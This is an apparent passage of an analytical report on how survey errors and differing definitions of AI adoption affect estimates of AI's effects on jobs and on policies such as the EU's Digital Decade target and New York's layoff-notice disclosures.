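In Denmark, researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. In late 2024 they received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They asked specifically about AI chatbots, which leaves less room for confusion than asking about "AI".

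Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to by their employers. Other users earned about 4% more. These gaps already existed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours had changed since then and found no effect of chatbot use. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

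If some workers answered wrongly, the true effect could be slightly above the 2% limit. If 60% of these workers really used chatbots, and 90% of users and 5% of non-users said they did, the factor would be 0.83 and the limit would rise to 2.4%. Even the much worse error rates in the example of 1,000 firms would raise the limit only to 3.2%. The errors are also less likely to depend on the outcome here than in the BTOS supplement, because the earnings figures come from official records.

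Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, which also suggests that the answers about use were reasonably accurate. If the answers had been mostly noise, this difference should have disappeared too.

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces where workers said chatbots were encouraged with workplaces where they were not. They found no difference in total hours worked, and again ruled out effects larger than 2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because encouragement is a poor proxy for use. Where employers offered no encouragement, chatbot or training, 41% of workers had still used chatbots at work, compared with 76% where employers encouraged use but provided neither a chatbot nor training.

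That difference of 35 percentage points works like the factor in the formula. If the effect on employment depends on how many workers use chatbots, a 2% limit on the measured effect allows an effect of almost 6% for a workplace that goes from no users to all users. At workplaces that also provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used one, which would lower the limit from almost 6% to about 4%.

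Early-career workers' share of employment in these Danish occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots explain at most 0.14 points of that decline, because 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use and the share fell by at most a third of a point more at those workplaces than at others.

The calculation assumes that chatbots had no effect at workplaces that didn't encourage their use. If the effect followed workers' actual use, chatbots could account for at most 0.4 or 0.5 points given the same data, which is most of the fall. That is a much weaker limit than 0.14, though the study found no sign that workplaces encouraging chatbot use had lost more young workers. Better evidence against a large overall effect, because it doesn't depend on knowing who used chatbots, is that the 11 occupations kept a steady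 20% of all hours and earnings in the Danish economy before and after chatbots arrived.

Chatbots can also affect people who never use them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4% of non-users had new work because of chatbots, including teachers who had to deal with pupils' AI use. Comparing users with non-users misses any effect the two groups share.

A second Danish project shows how much "don't know" answers can matter. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) studied who adopts AI, not what it does to jobs, using surveys of firms and workers from 2023 and 2024 that were also linked to official records. Their main measure covers machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. By that measure, 31% of firms used AI, 46% did not and 23% did not know. They counted the "don't know" firms as non-users, and warn that this may weaken the associations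 they find.

If the uncertain firms used AI as often as the firms that gave an answer, about 13% of the supposed non-users were users, and a 5% effect would appear as 4.3%. If all the uncertain firms used AI, that share would be a third, and the effect would appear as 3.3%.

Reporting errors in the worker survey may differ by job, which would do more than shrink an estimated effect. In the survey, 53% of managers said their workplace used AI, compared with 24% of production workers. Pulito and colleagues think managers know more about the technology their firms use. A study comparing the pay of workers who do and don't report AI at their workplace would therefore partly be comparing managers with production workers.

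### Payments and job adverts

Measuring adoption from payment records does not require anyone to recognise AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked payments to AI companies through the spending platform Ramp with employment histories from online professional profiles, covering 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared it with firms that adopted later.

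Over the first two years, employment grew by about 10% at the top third of adopters by spending per employee, and entry-level employment there grew by 12%. The other adopters showed no significant change. On average, the top third spent about $34 a month per employee, and the others spent less than $3.

Since payment data miss free tools, some firms in the comparison group were probably already using AI. But this should have made any effect look smaller, so it can't explain the 10% growth.

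Firms' existing plans are a more likely explanation. A firm that is about to expand will probably both hire people and buy software. Kharazian and colleagues found that adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted AI, so they used later adopters as the comparison group. Even so, employment at the heavy spenders differed significantly from employment at the comparison firms in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. By the 24th month the estimated gain had reached 57%, although few firms had been in the data for that long. It is hard to believe that $34 a month per employee could cause that much growth. These firms also averaged only about 27 employees, so growth of 10% meant fewer than three extra people.

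*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about junior workers. It used résumés from 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms.

| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Employment result |
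| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Firms that report AI in their business functions | Use in more functions goes with job cuts |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots, according to workers | No difference |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Firms that pay for AI three months in a row | Growth at heavy spenders, no change at others |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertise for someone to integrate AI | Sharp fall in junior jobs |

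These firms are at different stages. One that hires a specialist to build AI into its work is probably planning to reorganise, while one that spends $100 a month may have bought a few chatbot subscriptions. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that datasets on AI measure different things and can therefore lead to different conclusions. The studies in the table could disagree even if each one measured its own kind of adoption accurately.

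Workers, too, choose whether to use AI. In European data, people who used generative AI were more likely to say that some of their tasks had disappeared. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that this link vanished when it compared people in the same occupation, possibly because people in jobs that were already changing were more likely to take up AI. Reporting errors may also have contributed. Comparing people within an occupation removes many of the real differences in AI use but not the wrong answers, so the factor in the formula gets smaller.

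### Exposure scores instead of usage

An exposure measure scores each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, so researchers don't have to ask people whether they use AI. The scores usually draw on O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each job. For one widely used set of scores, researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks. Economists can then compare employment in occupations with high and low scores, using payroll records or official surveys that contain no question about AI.

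With this method, nobody can wrongly answer that they don't use AI, the scores don't change when the public's idea of AI does, and the comparison includes people who lose work to AI without using it themselves. But the method assumes use instead of measuring it, so two firms with the same mix of occupations get the same score even if only one of them has ever used AI.

People may use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The study found meaningful use for only 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, although AI could in theory help with 94%.

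The shrinkage formula also applies here. Suppose that 60% of workers in highly exposed occupations use AI and 25% of workers in other occupations do. If AI reduced employment by 5% among users and had no effect on anyone else, employment would fall only about 1.8 percentage points more in the highly exposed occupations than in the others.

Pulito and colleagues tested whether AI exposure predicts adoption. They scored nearly 2,800 Danish firms on five exposure measures, based on each firm's mix of occupations in 2015, and checked which firms had adopted AI by 2023 or 2024. The best predictor was a measure that tracks year-to-year progress on AI benchmarks. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on it were about nine percentage points more likely to use AI. Measures based on patents or on the abilities of language models were not statistically significant predictors of adoption.

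The poor result for the language-model measure may partly reflect how the test defined AI. The test counted machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition as AI, but put generative AI in a separate category. A score for what chatbots can do may predict firms' chatbot use well even if it predicts their use of machine vision poorly.

### Actual use by occupation and task

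Until recently, researchers had little choice but to use exposure scores, because national surveys did not ask which tasks people used AI for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, added such questions to the RPS, their survey of US workers. There are about 2,000 tasks in the relevant O*NET list, far too many for a questionnaire, so they asked in stages:

1. Respondents typed in their occupation and chose from suggested matches.
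2. They saw the ten most important tasks in that occupation and ticked the ones they did.
3. They said which of those tasks they regularly used generative AI for.

Nearly 14,000 workers answered the survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Depending on the score, exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. The better scores are therefore useful for ranking occupations, but even they leave about half of the variation unexplained.

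The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives examples of the largest gaps. About 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with a predicted 61%. Their work involves sensitive records, and privacy rules may limit what they can put into a chatbot. Computer and office machine repairers (76%) and special education teachers (71%) used AI at roughly twice the predicted rates.

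Some of the surprising results may be errors, because the new measures still depend on people's own reports. The survey recorded AI use by 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. They may use it for planning or for messages to customers, but a sample of 14,000 can't have included many of them, and a few people wrongly answering yes would raise the rate considerably.

The survey also found large differences in AI use among people in the same job. At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. An exposure score gives everyone in an occupation the same number, so it can't show which of them use AI. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks. Age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers in similar jobs.

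Chat records can be misleading about which jobs AI is affecting, even when they are accurate about what people typed. Bick and colleagues compared their results with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and found that the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Software that sorts chats into tasks normally doesn't know the user's occupation, so it may record a lawyer's request to improve a contract as "editing" instead of legal drafting. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers.

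### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of job losses does not rely on anyone's report of using AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the GPT-4 ratings.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

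Misreported AI use cannot have produced this gap, but errors in the exposure scores could have distorted it. If some occupations have high scores without using AI heavily, and their employment has followed the same trend as elsewhere, the true effect on young workers would be larger than it appears. But Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative jobs tend to have higher exposure scores than their actual AI use justifies. If those jobs were already shrinking for reasons that predate AI, the estimated effect would include some losses that AI did not cause.

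Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results do not show how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs. By contrast, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, linked answers to the Annual Business Survey for 2022 and 2023 to tax records and found that exposed workers had gained relative to others.

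One of the payroll findings does depend on usage data. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this distinction from records of Claude conversations. Chat records agree poorly with other measures of use, so this finding is less secure than the basic comparison by age and exposure.

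Danish data show a similar fall in early-career jobs, but the fall was not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Something other than AI may have caused it, or firms may have stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had adopted it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss such a change in hiring even if every answer about AI use were correct.

### How much wrong answers can explain

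Reporting errors alone are unlikely to explain why so many studies find little effect on jobs. For a true 5% fall in employment to appear as less than 0.5%, errors would have to shrink the measured effect to less than a tenth of its true size. If half of users and 2% of non-users say they use AI, that happens only when about 95% of firms actually use it. Usage could be that high if the definition of AI includes route planners and spam filters. It is much less plausible for chatbots in Denmark in 2024, when most workers at firms without chatbot initiatives had not used chatbots, though a large minority had.

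Several of the findings do not involve sorting people into users and non-users. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no. These workers may have been wrong about their earnings, but not because they misunderstood what counts as using AI.

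Low intensity of use is a better explanation. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point out that US workers spent only 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned all that saved time into job cuts, total employment would have been only about 2% lower, a drop that is hard to detect in a household survey.

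Meng and Chen then asked whether existing comparisons of exposed and less exposed occupations could rule out such cuts. Workers report saving about 22 minutes for every hour they spend using AI. In one comparison, the data could rule out only job losses equivalent to more than about 23 minutes of work per hour of AI use. So a study could find no clear effect on employment even if every minute saved had led to job cuts. The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way, and Meng and Chen could not confirm either assumption.

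Overlooked use would, unexpectedly, lower the limit on how much work could have been lost per hour of AI use. Suppose workers forget a fifth of the time they spend using AI, and the forgotten time saves as much work per hour as the rest. The employment data stay the same, but any lost work is spread over more hours of AI use, so the limit falls from about 23 minutes per hour to about 19. That is less than the 22 minutes saved, so the data would rule out the possibility that employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts.

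Undercounting AI users also distorts productivity estimates when researchers divide a total gain by the number of users. If AI raises productivity across an economy by 0.5% and a survey finds that 20% of firms use it, the average gain at those firms appears to be 2.5%, assuming all firms are the same size. If 40% of firms really use AI, the average gain is only 1.25%. Firms that wrongly report not using AI therefore make it look more effective in this calculation, but less effective when researchers compare reported users with reported non-users.

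## Policies that rest on usage figures

Governments use AI adoption figures to set targets for firms, find people who need help and watch for job losses. These purposes require different definitions of use, so a wrong survey answer that undermines one policy may not harm another.

### The EU target for firms

The EU's Digital Decade programme, which became law in 2022, set a target that by 2030 at least 75% of enterprises should have taken up one or more of cloud computing services, big data and artificial intelligence, in line with their business operations. Because any one of these is enough, the EU could reach the target without any firm using AI.

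AI use alone is still far below 75%. According to Digital Watch's *EU's 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress*, nearly one in five businesses uses AI, after a 48% rise during 2025. Some of that growth may have occurred because the EU enterprise survey added an item on pictures, video and sound that year. If a tenth of the AI users in 2025 ticked only the new item, then without it the rate would have been 18% instead of 20%, and growth would have been about a third instead of 48%.

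The combined target is much less sensitive to the list. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 firms use cloud services or analyse big data, 160 of those 550 also use AI, and another 40 firms use only AI.

| | Everyone answers correctly | Half of AI users say no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI rate | 20% | 10% |
| Combined rate | 59% | 57% |

The false "no" answers halve the AI rate but lower the combined rate by only two points. The effect on the combined rate may be even smaller in practice, because embedded AI often comes in software that firms rent online. A manager who overlooks the AI in an accounting package may still report the package as a cloud service.

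A two-point error would matter only if the combined rate were close to 75% in 2030, because it could then affect whether the EU was judged to have met its goal. A bigger limitation is that the survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up most of the EU's businesses.

Confusion about what counts as AI therefore has fairly little effect on the target, but only because the target measures so little about AI. The words "taken up" suggest a decision by the firm, but a firm counts if it ticks one item on the list, however slight its use. Officials who want to know whether firms are reorganising around AI would have to look at the AI rate by itself. That rate depends heavily on the list and the wording, which were enough to reverse the ranking of the United States and the EU.

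### Help for people who don't use AI

A training programme for non-users needs to know who lacks access or skills, but people can also say no to a survey because they don't realise that a tool they use is AI. A market trader might use the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp to word messages to suppliers, and think of it as part of WhatsApp. She would probably say yes to Brazil's 2025 household survey, which names Meta AI in its question. But she might well say no to the UN Development Programme's question, which names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and be counted as a non-user despite already using an AI assistant.

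Her neighbour also says no, because he can't afford enough mobile data, and so does her sister, who has tried a chatbot and dislikes it. A usage rate counts all three as non-users, but a subsidy would help the neighbour, while the trader might benefit from a lesson on checking AI's answers. She doesn't need an introduction to the tool, and her sister may not want anything.

Asking people why they don't use AI would distinguish some of them. Surveys in Austria, Brazil, Colombia and Slovenia do this, according to the ITU group's comparison of questionnaires. The group left reasons for non-use and skills out of its five priorities for new questions because it considered such topics either not of broad interest or not yet well enough defined. That is understandable for a first set of international statistics, but these are the two things that someone planning a course most needs to know. A question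 about reasons also won't identify the trader unless one of the answers fits someone who has never thought about using AI.

There is indirect evidence that such errors vary between groups. Scores in Pew's quiz rose with education, and older people in Britain were less confident of recognising AI. But these results concern recognition, and someone who can't recognise AI in a spam filter may still know whether they have used ChatGPT. No survey discussed here has compared people's answers with records of their use by education, age or country, and the ITU group was still calling for tests of how understanding varies between demographic groups.

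In the internet surveys, using the internet without realizing it had little to do with age or education but differed widely between countries, so guessing at the pattern for AI would be risky. AI use could also differ widely in this way if people in some countries mostly come across it inside a messaging app. Survey methods may add to the differences, because interviewers can explain what a question means, while people filling in an online form usually have to interpret it themselves.

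Even if researchers knew which group made more mistakes, they could still misjudge where a programme would reach the wrong people. The following numbers are invented and based on the assumption that everyone who reports using AI does use it.

| Out of 1,000 people | Aged 70 and over | Under 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI | 300 | 700 |
| Use AI but say no | 150 | 140 |
| Don't use AI and say no | 700 | 300 |
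| Users as a share of all who say no | 18% | 32% |

Half of the older AI users wrongly say they don't use AI, compared with a fifth of the younger ones. But if a course enrolled everyone who said no, existing users would make up a larger share of the young participants than of the older ones, because fewer young people are real non-users.

When a policy offers AI training to people who say they don't use AI, a false yes may do more harm than a false no. If a trader who uses AI says no, offering her a course she doesn't need wastes a place. But someone who says yes because they read an AI summary in a search engine, and doesn't know how to use a chatbot, may never be offered help. A programme that lets people enrol regardless of their survey answers avoids the worst effects of both errors, and can use the survey only to estimate how many places to provide.

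### Federal plans to track job losses

Goldschlag explains that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the three main federal statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labour market. The plan and two bills in Congress would bring this work together in an AI Workforce Research Hub.

According to *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Congress also attached an instruction to the 2026 federal budget calling on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement." That spring, nine senators from both parties wrote to the agencies to encourage this work. The paper suggests that the hub could set common standards for usage data from AI developers and employers, who now define their terms inconsistently.

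Better usage rates would help such a hub, but they can't be used to determine whether a job would still exist without AI, which is the hub's main question. Goldschlag notes that surveys of workers are poorly suited to learning why firms hire people or lay them off. Workers who lose their jobs may never be told why.

Another approach is to ask employers directly. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The department would publish the results. House members introduced their own version in June 2026. New York has tried something similar on a smaller scale.

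### No ticked boxes in New York

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give the state advance notice of large layoffs. It covers private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). Since March 2025, the notice form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology.

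No employer has ticked the box to cite AI. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers over almost a year, affecting nearly 28,300 employees. In December 2026, Giella still reported no notices citing AI.

The form is ambiguous. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state added the box without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also wonder what counts as automation and whether technology has to be the only cause, though the word "contributed" should settle the last point. Gutstein and Uddin, by contrast, treat the disclosure as a requirement. If an employer leaves the single box blank, officials can't tell whether it meant no or skipped the question.

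But confusion about the term "AI" doesn't explain the zero well, because the box covers automation of every kind. A company that replaced warehouse packers with conveyor belts should have ticked it too. Technology very likely contributed to at least some of those 28,300 job losses.

Employers also had little reason to tick the box, since doing so could bring bad publicity and leaving it blank had no obvious drawback. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named their likely reluctance as an obstacle two months before the box appeared.

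Some employers are willing to blame AI elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts job cuts across the United States, found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 of them in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The same share of the job losses in New York's notices would be about 5,900 people. The comparison is loose, since those notices date mostly from 2025 and big technology companies elsewhere may account for many of the national cuts, but 5,900 is still far above zero. A company may want to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, but not want to tell a state labour department the same thing. So the national count could easily be too high and New York's too low.

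The best evidence that such layoffs are uncommon comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's annual survey of firms in its region. In August 2025, the New York Fed (2025) found that 1% of service firms had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. A year later, it put the share at 4%. No manufacturers reported such layoffs in either year. These are shares of firms that use AI, so the shares of all firms would be lower. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* confirms this base for the 2026 figure.

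A rate that low could produce a zero by chance. If 1% of employers filing notices had cut jobs partly because of technology, and all of them answered truthfully, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the 162 would tick the box. At 2%, the chance falls to 4%. The true rate among these employers should be higher than in the Fed's survey, because all of them were laying people off and the box covers more than AI. But the Fed's survey can include layoffs too small to require a notice.

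In the Fed's figures, the share of service firms reporting AI layoffs fell from 10% in 2024 to 1%, even as AI was spreading. This suggests that the sample is small or that firms are unsure what counts as an AI layoff.

The most plausible explanation for New York's zero is that AI caused few mass layoffs there and that employers who could have ticked the box saw no need to. Ambiguity about what counts as AI mainly gave those employers an excuse. The blank boxes can't show how much each factor contributed.

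Even if every firm answered honestly, layoff notices wouldn't show the jobs that firms decided not to fill. The New York Fed (2026) found that some firms had scaled back hiring because of AI, and the payroll data on young Americans also pointed to reduced hiring. Under a bill passed by New York's legislature, businesses with more than 50 employees and publicly traded companies would report every year on jobs lost, jobs created, changes in hours and posts left unfilled because of AI (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026.

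### One layoff under several laws

Other states are copying New York's idea but not its wording. The table compares the main laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Status | Link between technology and job loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York layoff notice | In use since March 2025 | Technology or automation "contributed" |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Connected to AI or other technological change |
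| California SB 951 | In force from July 2027 | Caused by AI or other automated technology |
| New York automation displacement bill | Proposed in 2026 | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Displaced because of AI |

Suppose an insurer closes a claims office because it has lost customers and AI now handles the simplest claims. AI clearly contributed, so the insurer should tick New York's box. But people could disagree about whether AI caused the closure or a substantial part of it. The closure could therefore appear in one state's statistics and not in another's, even if the insurer answers honestly in both.

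Penalties will also affect how employers answer. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new Californian law leaves the existing penalties unchanged. New York's automation displacement bill goes much further. National Law Review reports that affected workers would get 90 days of continued pay or a place in a retraining programme, and that deliberate violations could cost an employer up to $10,000 a day. Employers would have a strong reason to report honestly if they expected inspectors to check, but an even stronger reason to blame the layoffs on something other than automation if they didn't.

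Another New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would write the disclosure into the layoff law. This would usefully settle whether employers have to answer, but it wouldn't make their answers easier to verify.

### When a rough figure is good enough

Policymakers rarely need exact figures, and waiting for them has drawbacks. An indicator that is always too low can still show when AI use speeds up, if its errors are stable. The Foundation for American Innovation calls consistent definitions over time "arguably the most important reason" to invest in federal data now. A government that changed its question every year in search of a perfect one would be unable to measure a trend.

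This argument is strongest for reversible decisions that depend on the direction of a trend. If a stable survey shows AI use climbing quickly in an industry, a labour ministry can reasonably commission a closer study or start planning courses there. It doesn't matter much whether the true rate is 25% or 35%, because acting on an early and slightly mistaken warning does little harm.

The argument is weaker when funding depends on the level of usage. A ministry that pays for a training place for every non-user needs to know how many there are, and a reported usage rate of 25% when the truth is 50% would make it buy 50% more places than it needed. The argument also fails when governments divide money between groups whose error rates differ, even if those rates are steady. Goldschlag also reports that the Census Bureau withholds about 28% of the BTOS's state-level figures to protect confidentiality,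 which makes the survey harder for state governments to use.

An indicator must also respond to what it is supposed to measure. New York's count has stayed at zero, and it would have stayed there even if AI-related layoffs had doubled, as long as employers kept leaving the box blank. Challenger's count has risen by a factor of 2.6 in a year, but it would also rise if employers became more willing to mention AI. Either count could justify checking the payroll records of a few dozen employers, but neither is a sound basis for deciding how much to spend on unemployment benefits.

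## Better ways to measure AI use

Most fixes for wrong survey answers about AI use reduce one kind of error but add another. A list of AI tools reminds people of use they had forgotten, but it also gives non-users more chances to tick a tool by mistake. Payment records don't depend on what people think counts as AI, but they leave out people who use only free tools.

### Activities or areas of life

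The ITU expert group recommends two formats, questions about activities and questions about areas of life. Both should reduce the number of people who use AI but say they don't, because they give people something specific to remember.

Updating a list of activities makes it harder to compare countries and years. Areas of life need fewer updates and match the way governments divide up policy, but some uses are hard to place in them, such as job searching, one of the group's own examples. An unemployed man who writes a cover letter with a chatbot would probably say yes to "writing a text", but he might say no to both "work" and "education".

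The group also suggests that early survey rounds include an open question about uses that fit none of the options. Statisticians could then add the common answers to the list. This would reduce the number of AI users who wrongly answer no, but someone has to classify the answers, and each addition could make the results no longer comparable with earlier rounds.

Until cognitive interviews show which format works better, it seems safest to ask about activities first and then ask which area of life each ticked activity belongs to. The man with the cover letter would then count as a user even if he couldn't decide where job searching belonged, and his uncertainty would affect only the breakdown by area.

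### Product names and long lists

Gallup names products in its questions because the names help people remember. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids product names because they date quickly and narrow respondents' attention. The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted AI questions for US government surveys that name ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Midjourney. According to an accompanying note, the wording may need updating because the goal is to follow "the latest and most powerful available AI tools".

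That goal doesn't suit a long-running series. If the definition always moves to the newest tools, someone who keeps using an older one could drop out of the figures without changing their habits. A better rule would be to keep the description of the activity fixed, treat the tool names as examples and tell people to include similar tools.

Lists have a different weakness, because small errors on each item add up. Suppose a survey lists eight technologies, and 1% of firms that don't use AI wrongly tick each one. If the mistakes are independent, nearly 8% of these firms will tick at least one and count as users. If 10% of all firms really use AI, these mistakes would add about seven percentage points to the measured adoption rate.

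Researchers can check for careless ticking by adding an invented tool to the survey's list. If 1% of respondents tick it, probably about 1% tick each real item carelessly too. This won't catch people who sincerely mistake ordinary software for AI. It is more useful to ask respondents to name the tool or describe what they did with it, because an analyst can then exclude answers that describe a till or a scripted help window.

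Detailed questions also take time to answer. The Census Bureau estimated that its revised AI supplement, which covers a broad range of business functions, would take a business 20 minutes. Tired respondents may start to guess, so long lists suit an occasional supplement better than a fortnightly form.

### Frequency and concealed use

Questions about frequency can go wrong even when everyone agrees on what AI is. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) analysed 98 interviews at a software company, where staff rated their AI use from 0 to 5. On most forms, 5 meant "most working days", but on one team's form it meant several times a day. On that team, 94% of people scored 4 or 5, compared with 55% of people who used the standard forms.

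Verì declined to treat the combined figure of 68% as a common measure of behaviour. One team, whose scale was labelled differently, scored higher than the rest. The label can't easily explain the gap, since "several times a day" is a stricter standard and should have lowered the team's scores. The team may have used AI more, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

Some members of the ITU group suggested frequency categories such as "rare", "frequent" and "near-constant", which would cause the same problem. Counting days is clearer. The Foundation for American Innovation's draft asks people on how many days last week they used generative AI for work, with the options 0, 1, 2–4 and 5 or more.

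Clearer wording doesn't help when people would rather not admit to using AI. In that case, researchers can use a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to reveal a particular answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes one on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw two lists of three statements about their recent studies. One list, chosen at random, also had a fourth statement about having used AI to help complete a study. Participants reported only how many statements on each list were true. If the average for a list is 1.20 without the AI statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people have used AI.

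The list experiment put AI use at 14%, compared with 11% among people who answered a direct question. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign of concealment. The list experiment also added a lot of random error. Its range was 10% to 19% with 1,996 people, while the direct question's was 9% to 14% with only 504. List experiments are worth using where people have a strong reason to hide their AI use, but not in routine surveys.

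### Asking the old and new questions together

When a statistical office changes a question, it can avoid losing its series by asking both versions at once. The Census Bureau could have done this in November 2025, when it broadened the BTOS question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an economist at the bureau opposed the change because it meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth since 2023. A split sample would have prevented much of that loss. It works as follows:

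1. For a few rounds, the office randomly gives half the firms the old question and half the new one. The rest of the form is identical.
2. Random assignment makes the two halves alike in their actual AI use, apart from chance. Any larger difference between their rates comes from the wording.
3. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives a conversion factor. If the rates are 17% and 10%, the factor is 1.7.
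4. The office repeats the calculation for each sector.
5. It multiplies each sector's earlier rates by that sector's factor, then combines the sectors into a national series.

Skipping the fourth step and using one national factor creates a problem, as a hypothetical economy with equal numbers of service firms and factories shows.

| | Services | Factories | All firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changeover, old question | 20% | 4% | 12% |
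| Changeover, new question | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| Conversion factor | 1.5 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Two years earlier, old question | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Earlier rate with each sector's factor | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Earlier rate with the national factor | 7% | 3.5% | 5.25% |

When each sector has its own factor, services and factories both start at 6%, but the national factor makes services seem twice as likely as factories to have used AI from the beginning. It also makes the national total too low, because services made up a smaller share of reported use two years earlier than at the changeover.

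Sector factors need many more responses than a national one. According to Goldschlag, each BTOS panel has about 200,000 firms, of which 10% to 15% respond. With 10,000 responses to each version, a national factor of 1.7 would have a margin of error from about 1.6 to 1.8. A sector with 500 responses to each version is much harder. If the rates were about 5% and 12%, as in manufacturing, the factor could lie anywhere from 1.6 to 4.1. Running the split for twelve weeks, until every panel had answered once, would narrow that range to about 2.1 to 3.1. (Survey weights would make all these ranges somewhat wider.)

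While the sample is split, the published figures are less precise because only half the firms answer each version. The factor may also change as AI spreads to other kinds of work, so the office could keep a tenth of the sample on the old question for a year or two to track any change.

Asking every firm both questions would be cheaper, but answering one can influence the answer to the other. A manager who has just answered no to the question about production might take the broader question as a hint to think harder. Borrowing a factor from elsewhere is cheaper still, but the resulting estimate can be very inaccurate. The St. Louis Fed projection based on a European ratio was twice the rate measured with the new American question.

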